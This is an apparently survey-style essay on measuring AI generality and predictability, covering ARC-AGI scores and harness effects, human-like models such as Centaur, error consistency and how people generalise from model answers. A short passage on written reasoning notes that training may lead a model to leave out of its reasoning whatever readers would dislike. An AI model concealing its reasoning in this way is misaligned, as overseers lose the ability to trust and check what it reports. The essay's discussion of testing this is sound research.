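Built-in knowledge lowers a system's score in two ways, because it increases the denominator and reduces the difficulty in the numerator. A system that starts with the complete solution to a task scores zero on that task, however well it performs. This follows from Chollet's purpose, but it means the formula doesn't measure reliability, and a hospital would probably prefer a system that already has the solution to one that learns quickly.

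Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, for the same reason nobody can calculate universal intelligence. *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) proposed a version that a computer can calculate. Systems write programs as diagrams of connected blocks, and a task counts as difficult if its program is unlike the nearest ones in the training data. This gives a number, but only for tasks whose programs can be written as these diagrams.

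### What a solver faces in the ARC tests

Chollet also built a test on these principles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. In each task, the solver sees about three pairs of coloured grids, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then receives a new first grid and must construct the second, including working out its height and width. In one task the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and in another a red object moves until it touches a blue one. The solver has three attempts, and only an exact answer counts.

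Every task has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 tasks private so that developers could not prepare for them. The tasks require no language or schooling, only "core knowledge", which some psychologists believe people are born with. It includes the expectation that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, and the ability to compare small quantities.

After AI systems made progress on the first test, a second followed. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the tests, describes the ARC-AGI-2 tasks as chains of transformations. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, so it is hard to guess the outcome without working through every step.

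ARC-AGI-3 was the first major change of format since 2019, according to the organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The older tests give the solver all the evidence at the start, whereas ARC-AGI-3 puts it in a small turn-based game with no instructions. It has to try actions to see what they do, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win over a series of levels. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) uses the older tests to examine whether a system can apply an abstract idea to a new case, and ARC-AGI-3 to examine whether it revises its ideas as evidence comes in. The paper treats the scores as diagnostic aids rather than a definition of reasoning.

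The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take. Each action yields a little information about the game, so the count is a rough measure of experience, the *E* in Chollet's formula. The score doesn't measure priors. Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems with more built-in knowledge than a test assumes should not take it, and a language model that has read much of the internet surely knows far more than the basic facts this test assumes, such as that objects persist. Adult players also bring years of acquired knowledge, so the comparison still has some value. But an AI system may need few actions because it learns quickly or because it started with more knowledge, and the score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

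### The scores so far

In a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, more than 1,200 people completed over 3,900 games. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that the best AI system, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58%. It learnt by trial and error and was not a language model. When the full test came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing the test, reported that people could reliably solve the games, while AI systems struggled without extensive external scaffolding.

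Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly everything under one set of conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives results on a set of games that is not public, at six settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
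| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize set a human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

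A score of 100% is above average human performance. ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games, but not every person solves every level, and the baseline leaves out those who don't. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published in July 2026, OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

### Does flexibility belong to the model or the harness?

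The two harnesses differ in what information they keep available to the model. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories instead of letting them overflow.

OpenAI had already found that this matters with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a similar effect.

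Chollet's framework helps explain why. It describes an intelligent system as having a stored state and a procedure for updating that state after feedback. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed during a game, so anything it learns about the game must be in the material the harness passes back to it. A harness that discards most of this material removes part of what the system has learnt. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures the flexibility of the model and harness together.

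The model still matters a great deal. Neither harness contains knowledge of the games. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Astra could also make up for some of its lost reasoning by taking good notes. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same conditions. The Provider Adapter score is a better guide to what customers will get if their software manages memory as OpenAI intends.

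People who ignore the difference can badly misjudge progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, used a different harness for each. TNW had itself published the comparison without mentioning the different harnesses. The like-for-like increase, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

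The harness also affects how easily a user can predict the results of changing a setting. The amount of reasoning hardly changes the score with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, going from no reasoning to a little halves the score, and going from a little to the maximum more than triples it. A company that builds Astra into its own software needs to know which pattern to expect, but can't infer it from the model's name.

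### Why ARC Prize does not call the result AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it maintained that position in September. Each game in the test has a fixed format, deterministic rules and a definite goal to find. Outside the test, the same action can have different results on different days, and people often have to decide what the goal should be.

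Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested at Astra's launch that people might look back on it as the model that marked AGI's arrival. A reader can accept every score in the table and still reject this suggestion, because the scores show efficient learning over a narrow scope.

For prediction, it matters more whether a system's ARC score indicates how well it will do other work. Chollet wrote that an ideal test would establish this by measuring the statistical relationship between its scores and success on a range of real tasks. The results for Astra don't include such a measurement. Dhar and colleagues found that ARC scores did not reliably match performance on practical work, which is a reason not to assume that the relationship is strong, although their evidence predates Astra.

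### Abilities that may be missing

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, first released in March and revised in August, make a direct link between flexibility and prediction. They argue that AI systems learn from records of what people say and do, which seldom include the mental processes behind them. As a result, they say, models are weak in six areas:

- metacognition, which includes knowing one's limits and monitoring one's own work
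- cognitive flexibility, or changing strategy when the rules change or the current strategy fails
- lifelong learning
- abductive reasoning, the leap from observations to a possible new explanation
- social and common-sense reasoning
- emotional intelligence

Without these abilities, they claim, our intuitions about how AI behaviour carries over from one task to another are "dramatically off the mark".

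Mineault and colleagues' most vivid evidence is a small chess test. They asked each of three leading models from late 2025 ten times to build a web page with three exercises in which the player must find checkmate in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, but often set up impossible positions. When the researchers gave one coding system repeated feedback, it kept trying the same failed approach, although it had already loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions. A novice programmer might have struggled with the draggable pieces, but would have checked that the exercises worked.

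This is a good example of a failure people would not expect, but it comes from one task, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. Mineault and colleagues thought developers might soon fix the failure.

They also sorted 37 benchmarks from the launches of three models by the most advanced mental function each one tests. Few tested the functions they think AI lacks, with ARC-AGI-2 and a customer service test the clear exceptions. This shows that companies seldom publish measurements of these abilities, not that the models lack them. Users therefore have little evidence from which to predict performance that depends on them.

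Mineault and colleagues also use data from METR, which measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. They compare the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time with the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work, the first length would be about 0.32 of the second. The ratio is about 0.19 for models since GPT-4 and about 0.04 for people. A lower ratio means that success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. Mineault and colleagues attribute the slower fall in people to their ability to notice and recover from mistakes.

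Under their formula, three workers who each complete half of all ten-hour tasks would compare as follows:

| Pattern of success | Length completed 80% of the time | Success on 100-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk of failure | 3.2 hours | 0.1% |
| Models since GPT-4 | 1.9 hours | 4% |
| People | 0.4 hours | 20% |

The human pattern is the best of the three for very long tasks, but it doesn't make success easier to predict. Someone who needs 80% reliability could give this human worker only tasks of up to about 25 minutes, and task length is a weaker predictor of whether the worker will finish. The ratio for people may also have little to do with recovering from mistakes. If the data combine people of different skill, success rates would fall slowly as tasks get longer even if nobody recovered from errors, because the people who succeed at long tasks would mostly be the most skilled.

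The evidence on cognitive flexibility is the most out of date. Mineault and colleagues cite ARC-AGI-2 to show that people quickly work out unfamiliar rules while models struggle, but a month after their revision, Astra used fewer actions than people on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3. That result does not address the other five abilities. Mineault and colleagues also did not ask anyone to predict what a model would do, so their claim about intuition is a plausible explanation that they did not test.

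### Would a more flexible system be easier to predict?

There is a good argument that human-like flexibility would make AI systems easier to predict. A system limited to local generalisation succeeds only where its training examples were dense, and users, like those in Gans's model, can't see where that is. A system that could learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples would depend less on its training data. Its remaining failures would be more likely to come from things a user can see, such as how complicated the task is or how little information the user has provided.

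Mineault and colleagues expect a further benefit from metacognition. A system that detects when a task is beyond its abilities can warn its user, who then has to predict only whether the warning is reliable.

However, a system could learn from as few examples as a person and still find different things difficult, so it could fail in ways people wouldn't expect. ARC-AGI-3 provides little evidence on this, because its score compares how many actions people and systems need and doesn't measure whether they struggle at the same points. Whether human-like concepts and errors make a system easier to understand is a separate question.

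Flexibility can also make predictions go out of date. Chollet measures skill by freezing the program a learner has produced and testing the frozen copy. He calls this freezing a conceptual device and notes that in real use the whole system goes on adapting. Suppose a clinic tests an assistant in January and finds that it misreads one doctor's abbreviations. By June it may have learnt them from corrections, and may also have picked up a bad habit from a careless colleague. The January results would then include a fault the assistant no longer has and miss a new one. A second clinic with the same product would have a different assistant by June, so neither could rely on the other's records.

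This problem is smaller for a model that has fixed parameters and an empty memory at the start of each job, because it starts from the same state every time. The problem grows as harnesses keep more information from one job to the next. The clinic could reset the assistant's memory before each job, which would keep the January results valid but lose what the assistant had learnt. Or it could let the assistant keep learning and retest it every month, with new questions so that it can't rely on remembered answers.

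A flexible system's success can be easier to predict than its specific actions. In another of ARC Prize's experiments, Astra could write and run code, and it built a new set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols. After enough similar games, an observer could be confident that Astra would win the next one but have little idea what tools it would build.

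Forecasts of average scores have not been reliable either. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize expected that AI systems would still need more actions than people, even in games they solved. Instead, frontier models that work out a game's rules generally play it about as efficiently as people do.

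## Are human-like systems more intelligible to people?

People who have to guess where a system will go wrong usually start from what they know about other people. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance applies the laws of physics. The design stance relies on what the thing is for, so we expect an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven even if we don't know whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance treats the thing as an agent. We work out what it wants and what it should believe given what it has seen, and we expect it to act sensibly on both. Someone who doesn't know how a chess program searches can still predict that it will capture an undefended queen. According to research reviewed in *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* (Bigelow and Ullman, 2025), people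 understand many of one another's actions this way, as plans built from beliefs, goals and intentions.

The case for human-like AI is that people have a lifetime's practice with the intentional stance, so a system with human concepts, reasons and weaknesses should be easy to predict without special training. The weaknesses are important because the stance assumes that an agent acts sensibly, which makes it a poor guide to mistakes. We mostly foresee a friend's mistakes by imagining what we would overlook in her place, and this works only if she overlooks much the same things.

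A system can be like a person in some ways and not in others. A satellite navigation system may have a warm voice but otherwise be nothing like a person. A program could make the same spelling mistakes as a ten-year-old by copying them from a list, without having any of the child's ideas about how words sound. Researchers therefore measure several kinds of likeness separately. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* distinguishes studies that compare the behaviour of people and networks, such as how they classify pictures, from studies that compare what goes on inside them.

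### Failing on the same things

The usual way to compare mistakes is error consistency, the subject of *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compared people with an older type of image-recognition network. Two accurate systems will agree on most pictures simply because both are usually right, so the measure removes the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = p_A\,p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

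Here *p*ₒ is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated, given their accuracies *p*_A and *p*_B. A κ (kappa) of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

*LAION-C* (2025), which tested image models on unusual pictures, reports κ values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people, and concludes that their behaviour still differs quite a lot. Suppose a person and a model each get about 90% of pictures right. If κ is 0.45, the model fails on about half of the pictures the person gets wrong and 5.5% of those the person gets right. If κ is 0.15, it fails on about 24% and 8.5% respectively. Someone who finds a picture easy can therefore lower their estimate of the model's chance of error from 10% to between 5.5% and 8.5%. This is useful, but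 between half and three-quarters of the model's errors are still on pictures the person gets right.

Error consistency is also limited because, as *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) defines it, it depends only on whether each answer is correct. If a person mistakes a blurred cat for a dog and a model mistakes it for a fire engine, this counts as agreement, though most people could foresee only the first mistake.

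Newer models make fewer recognisable mistakes in describing pictures, but they may still use different evidence from people. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compared people's descriptions of pictures with those produced by AI models. Model descriptions without errors averaged 0.71 on a score of similarity to human ones, while those with errors in understanding the scene averaged 0.47. In the most recent class of models, the only type of error that remained significant was "spatial dependence", which suggests that these models sometimes rely on different parts of an image from people. For example, a model that recognises kitchens by their floor tiles might label most kitchens correctly but mistake a tiled bathroom for a kitchen.

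### Sorting the world as people do

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tried to measure and change the concepts behind such judgements. They used a standard psychology test in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out.

A vision model turns each picture into a long list of numbers. Multiplying two lists together, number by number, and adding up the results gives the similarity *S* of the two pictures. The most similar pair stays together, and the third picture is the odd one out. The model's confidence that pictures 1 and 2 belong together is

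$$p_{12} = \frac{e^{S_{12}}}{e^{S_{12}} + e^{S_{13}} + e^{S_{23}}}$$

For example, if the similarity is 2 for a dog and a fish, 1 for a dog and a chair, and 0 for a fish and a chair, the model rejects the chair with about 67% confidence.

Muttenthaler and colleagues suspected that models were good at fine distinctions, such as between breeds of dog, but poor at broad ones, such as between animals and furniture. One standard model placed pictures of lizards close to pictures of plants and fruit because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. To correct this, the researchers adjusted a "teacher" model to imitate people's choices, using 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects. They then used the teacher to generate judgements about ten million new sets of three pictures, and trained other models on these.

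The results were tested on a new set of human judgements at three levels. Random guessing would match the human choice a third of the time.

| Type of judgement | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At the boundary of a category | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

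The trained models could score higher than the rate at which people agreed with each other because the test compared the models with the majority's choice, and individuals often disagree with the majority.

The result that matters most for prediction is that, after the extra training, the models' uncertainty about broad categories correlated with how long people took to answer (about 0.5). Before the training, there was almost no correlation (0.18 at most). A user who finds a comparison difficult would therefore have some reason to expect such a model to be uncertain too.

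The training also improved the models' accuracy in 32 of 40 tests in which a model had to classify pictures after seeing only one example of each class, and on pictures chosen because models tend to misclassify them. Google DeepMind (2025), which employs several of the researchers, described the project as a step towards "more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems". But nobody in the study tried to predict what a model would do, so the evidence that users would find the models more intuitive is indirect. Muttenthaler and colleagues also point out that concepts may vary between individuals and cultures, so a model that matches the majority may be less intelligible to somebody who groups things differently. And they don't think a technical system should always copy human judgement, which has flaws.

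### A model trained on human choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, the most ambitious attempt at human-like behaviour. The researchers described 160 psychological experiments in plain text, including what each participant saw and chose, and trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B further on these descriptions. The data covered more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices. Training scored the model only on its predictions of participants' choices, so it learnt to predict what people did rather than how experimenters write instructions.

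Binz and colleagues scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower scores are better. For people outside the training data, the average was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised psychological models, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did better than Llama on experiments that Centaur had not trained on, including a familiar task retold with magic carpets instead of spaceships and a set of logic problems.

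Predicting a person's next choice from their earlier ones is easier than making human-like choices without them. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. In one of their tests, a player repeatedly picks one of two options. The first pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds swap. A sensible player changes options a few rounds after the swap. A forecaster that always predicts the player will repeat their last choice could be wrong only once in the game, but if it played by itself it would never change options.

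Centaur had this problem to some extent. Namazova and colleagues found that it predicted choices in this game better than Llama did, though those choices came from a simple learning formula rather than from people. When Centaur played by itself, it adapted more weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never adapted. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, it was much worse than people at switching rules and at sticking to the right one.

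The two groups disagree about another game, in which people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur's rewards and its style of exploration resembled people's when it played by itself. Namazova and colleagues measured how often it chose the better option with different numbers of turns left, and did not find the human pattern. Both findings could be correct, since they concern different statistics, but a system that matches people on one statistic and not another is an unreliable substitute for a person.

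*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* argues that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Liu and Ding (2025) tested this on four tasks in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks when they deleted the instructions, and on two when they deleted everything except the choices. When they replaced the instructions with an order to always choose the letter J, Centaur still predicted the participants' real choices.

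Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. Its response to the false order is weak evidence for this, because the rest of the text showed participants choosing other letters, and a good forecaster should notice that they were not obeying it. The trials without a task description are more convincing. Even so, Centaur did significantly better with the original text in every comparison, so it makes some use of the task description.

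According to Science (2025), other critics object that Centaur recalls more digits than people can and gives superhuman reaction times. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, sees it as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about treating similar behaviour as a sign of similar mechanisms. The model may still be useful in research. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) uses it to simulate 25 participants per experiment and reports that theories developed from such data can generalise to people.

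Centaur's results also show a limit to the argument from likeness. They measure how well a machine predicts people, and even the best model typically assigned a probability of only 64% to the choice a person made. People are familiar, but their individual choices are often hard to predict, and a perfect imitation of a person would be just as hard to predict. A bank would not want its payment software to vary as people do, even if its staff understood why it varied.

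### People look for the program behind the behaviour

People do not seem to judge agents by outward behaviour alone. Bigelow and Ullman tested this with small robots in mazes, controlled by programs made of coloured blocks such as "move forward" and "if path to left". Participants learnt the language in a short lesson. About 60% had never programmed, yet they answered at least 94% of the check questions correctly. Participants then watched pairs of programs run on the same maze and chose the better one.

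The researchers designed each pair so that the programs differed mainly in one respect. One program might reach the goal in fewer steps, have fewer blocks, or be able to solve more mazes besides the one on the screen. In the last case the two robots could make exactly the same moves, so only the code revealed the difference. The second experiment, with 323 participants after exclusions, asked some people which program was better and others which would solve more mazes:

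| Program chosen | When asked which is better | When asked which solves more mazes |
|---|---|---|
| The faster one | 88% | 60% |
| The shorter one | 66% | 44% |
| The one that solves more mazes | 62% | 63% |

The preferences for shorter and more general programs support Bigelow and Ullman's view that people care about the algorithm as well as the result. This fits a well-known objection to the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges can't tell its conversation from a person's. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Most people would think less of the machine once they knew about the table, even though its conversation would be faultless.

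People can care about the program without being able to predict from it. Participants could see every block, but they identified the more general program only 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. In the other two kinds of pair, both programs solved about the same number of mazes, but people tended to assume that the faster or longer one would solve more. The similar figures in the bottom row also don't prove that both groups were making the same judgement, because across individual pairs Bigelow and Ullman found no significant correlation between which programs people called better and which they thought would solve more mazes.

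If people have this much trouble with programs made of a few blocks, they are very unlikely to predict a language model's behavior from its billions of parameters, so they have to rely on the model's descriptions of itself.

### Explanations and written reasoning

Researchers can test an explanation by asking people to use it to predict what a system will do in other cases. Suppose a shop's chatbot agrees to take back a lamp and explains that the shop accepts anything unopened within thirty days. A reader would expect it to refuse an opened lamp. If it accepts that one too, the explanation was misleading, however sensible it sounded. Repeating the test over many cases, and comparing these predictions with those of people who saw only the chatbot's answers, would show how much the explanations help. Even an accurate explanation may make people feel better able to predict a system without improving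 their predictions, as the heatmaps in Schuff and colleagues' experiment did.

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, much as a colleague might think aloud. Reading that reasoning would be the most direct use of the intentional stance, because an overseer could see the system's apparent aims and beliefs in words. But the text helps only if it reflects what produces the answer. One way to check is to change a step and see whether the answer changes to match. For example, if someone changes a subtotal in the reasoning from £102 to £112, the final total should change by £10. If it stays the same, the model may have corrected the error, or it may not have used the written subtotal.

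Training could also weaken the connection between a model's written reasoning and its behaviour. If developers reward only correct answers, the reasoning may become hard for people to follow. If they reward reasoning that looks good, the model may leave out whatever readers would dislike. A readable transcript therefore justifies confidence only if somebody keeps testing whether it matches the model's behaviour.

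### When ordinary people give the instructions

The system also has to understand people, because one that misreads a request may competently do the wrong task. Most tests of the time used prompts that experts had refined for each task. In *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?*, Moreno Casares, Loe and colleagues (2022) instead studied how useful GPT-3 was to ordinary people who wrote their own prompts.

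They compared the cost of doing *n* similar jobs without the model and with it. Leaving out the averaging over different prompts and answers, the two costs are

$$C_H = n\,(L_H + \beta G), \qquad C_{H,M} = \alpha D + n\,\big[L_M + \gamma (W + U) + \delta V\big]$$

*L* is the loss from a poor answer, ranging from 0 (fully useful) to 1 (useless), and *G* is the effort of doing the job oneself. *D* is the one-time effort of devising a form of prompt. *W* is the effort of fitting the prompt to each job, *U* is the effort of finding the answer in the output, and *V* is the effort of checking it. The Greek letters convert effort into the same units as loss. A user who could foresee which answers would be good could reduce *V* by checking only the others, so a more predictable model would take less effort to use even if its answers were no better.

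Thirty-six volunteers wrote prompts for GPT-3 and judged the results, while 34 others did the same tasks unaided. The tasks were calculating discounts, writing to customers about their investments, proposing dishes from a list of ingredients, and writing songs for a two-year-old. Using GPT-3 took longer for every task except the songs. Its discounts and letters were also clearly less useful, with losses of 0.61 and 0.59, compared with 0.31 and 0.38 for people. The users were partly responsible, because a third of the prompts for letters left out information that the model needed.

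Moreno Casares and colleagues also tried to use difficulty to distinguish lack of ability from misunderstanding. If a model does well on the easiest jobs and worse on harder ones, it has probably understood the request and reached the limit of its ability. If it fails even on the easiest, it may not have understood what the user wanted. On the easiest discounts, such as a two-for-one offer, GPT-3's loss was 0.71 according to an outside rating, and they took this as a sign of misunderstanding. But their own framework allows that a model that understood perfectly and couldn't do sums would produce the same result. For the other tasks, the loss had no clear trend with difficulty.

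The figures are now of historical interest, because later models follow ordinary requests far better than GPT-3 did. The distinction still helps in deciding how to respond to a failure, since rewording the request may fix a misunderstanding but not a lack of ability. Moreno Casares and colleagues considered misunderstanding the more dangerous of the two, and gave the example of a model that is asked for the ingredients of a "brownie bomb" and explains how to make a real bomb.

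### Human manner without human limits

In the recipe task, people usually just named a dish. GPT-3 often wrote out a whole recipe, but included ingredients that were not on the list. A person who writes a detailed recipe has normally checked what ingredients they have, so the detail in GPT-3's recipes would misleadingly suggest the same care. Fluent language, like skill at chess, is better evidence of wider ability in a person than in a program. Someone who discusses tax law confidently and in the correct terms has probably studied it, and would probably say if they were unsure. But a language model may have learnt both the terms and the confidence from other people's writing.

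Moreno Casares and colleagues explained that a language model can carry out requests because it continues text as a person might, and people often follow a question with its answer. This makes it natural to think of a chatbot as a character that the model has learnt to play. Thinking of it this way helps users predict the chatbot's manner. A user who imagines a polite, well-read assistant will often be right about how it will greet an angry customer or respond to a cruel joke.

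The character a model plays is much less useful for predicting whether the model will succeed at a task, since an actor can play a surgeon convincingly without being able to operate. The character may also know less than the model does, as when a model writes dialogue for a child who can't multiply. A long conversation may shift the model into another character, and further training may change its behavior in ways the developers did not intend.

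Some systems that behave very little like people have become easier to understand with study. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself and never studied human games. Its aim was clear, so the intentional stance worked as well on it as on any opponent. But strong players at first lacked the ideas that made sense of some of its moves, such as giving up pieces for an advantage that appeared only much later. They studied its games and adopted some of its habits, including pushing a pawn up the edge of the board to cramp the enemy king. These players had years of training, and chess games end in a clear result. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice have neither that expertise nor a quick way to find out whether the advice was good.

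## Can people tell where a general system will succeed or fail?

Someone who starts using a chatbot tries it on a few questions and then decides what else to trust it with. If it explains a tax rule correctly, they may then ask about their pension, but they have learnt little about whether to ask it about a rash. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalisation function" for the way people infer, from the answers they have seen a system give, where else it will be right.

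### What people infer from one answer

Vafa and colleagues measured the function by giving people recruited online fifteen pairs of questions each. Participants first estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, 57 mostly on academic and professional subjects and 22 made up of puzzles meant to be hard for language models.

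Most randomly drawn pairs of questions did not change anyone's beliefs about the model. For example, most people think a correct answer about a television sitcom has no bearing on whether a model can do arithmetic. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages, and after each stage they used a small language model called BERT to find pairs more likely to change beliefs. They finished with 18,972 examples. Because of this selection, the examples are better evidence of how people generalise than of how often they do.

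People's revisions were regular enough to predict. On 492 question pairs held back for testing, BERT predicted which would change beliefs with an AUROC of 0.81, where guessing gives 0.5. A forecast based only on whether the model's first answer was right scored 0.60, and adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. GPT-4 scored 0.64, but it had only ten examples, while BERT was trained on more than 18,000.

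According to BERT's predictions, a wrong answer has a 46% chance of changing someone's belief about another question, compared with 32% for a right answer. The difficulty of the questions also seems to matter. People are unlikely to revise their view of whether a model can do complex chemistry after it correctly answers a basic question about colour, but they are more likely to if it gets that question wrong.

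These inferences would be sensible about a person, but they failed for some language models. After seeing Llama-2 70B correctly track which player was in which position on a soccer team, survey participants became more confident that it would answer a very similar question correctly, but it got that one wrong. It also correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which of two short stories described an obvious wrong.

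### Why a better model can do more damage

An ordinary benchmark fixes the questions in advance. When people choose the questions, their choice depends on what they think of the model, so a model's performance in use is

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\; t(x, f(x))$$

Here *f* is the model, and *t* is 1 if its answer to question *x* is correct and 0 otherwise. The term *h* is the share of delegated questions that are *x*. Improving a model raises *t* on some questions but also changes *h*, because impressed users delegate more questions.

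Suppose a user gains 1 point from a correct answer and loses 9 from an error. Delegating a question then benefits the user on average only if the chance of success is above 90%, and users delegate only when they believe it is.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions delegated | 100 | 500 |
| Right | 95 | 430 |
| Wrong | 5 | 70 |
| Net result | 95 − 45 = **+50** | 430 − 630 = **−200** |

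The strong model may well correctly answer every question that the weak one does. If users had given it only the original hundred questions, they would have gained at least 50. The loss comes from the other 400, on which it is right at most 84% of the time while users expect more than 90%.

Vafa and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one model correctly answers everything that another does and more, and neither is always right or always wrong, there is always some pattern of delegation under which the worse model performs better. The proof doesn't show that people delegate this way, which has to be tested with data.

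Their data on this point are less direct than the survey. Nobody in the study delegated anything. The researchers put questions to eight models and used BERT to estimate what a person would believe about one answer after seeing another. They scored each belief as

$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *b* is the estimated belief that the answer will be correct, and α is how much errors matter. A user with a given α should delegate when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), so the stakes in the invented case, with α = 9, give a threshold of 90%. These are the average scores for four of the models, rescaled so that the maximum is 1:

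| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds. It came last only at 99%, where the penalty for an error is 99 times the reward for a correct answer, and it was 0.013 behind Alpaca, a far weaker model. The table has no margins of error. So the stronger model still did best at the stakes of the invented case.

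Another problem is that the score can fall for a stronger model even when people judge it perfectly. Suppose a weak model gets half of all questions right and people give each answer a 50% chance, while a strong model gets 90% right and people give each answer 90%. At the 99% threshold, the weak model scores 0.5 and the strong one 0.17. This happens because the score at high stakes depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out wrong, and they have good reason to doubt a strong model less. Vafa and colleagues report qualitatively similar results with cross-entropy, which does reward accurate probabilities, so this problem may not explain the whole effect. Still, the evidence that GPT-4 in particular misled people into harmful delegation is weak. There is a much stronger case for the theoretical point that extra capability can do more harm than good if it leads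 people to give a model the wrong work.

### Easy questions were not safe questions

People would delegate well if models failed where people expected them to. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether models do fail in those places. They collected about 4.2 million answers from 32 models in OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM families. The five benchmarks covered sums of up to 100 digits, anagrams, questions about the largest city within a given distance of another, multiple-choice science questions, and practical tasks such as rewriting a schedule. The models received every question in fifteen phrasings.

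Each benchmark needed a measure of difficulty that matched people's expectations. The researchers used the number of carries for sums and the number of letters for anagrams. They asked people how likely a person was to fail, and used the answers to choose these measures and convert them to a common scale from 0 to 100. Unscrambling "efe" scored about 18, and "ngiotuq" (quoting) about 50.

For almost every model and benchmark, success fell markedly as questions became harder, so people could have used their own sense of difficulty to judge roughly where errors were more common.

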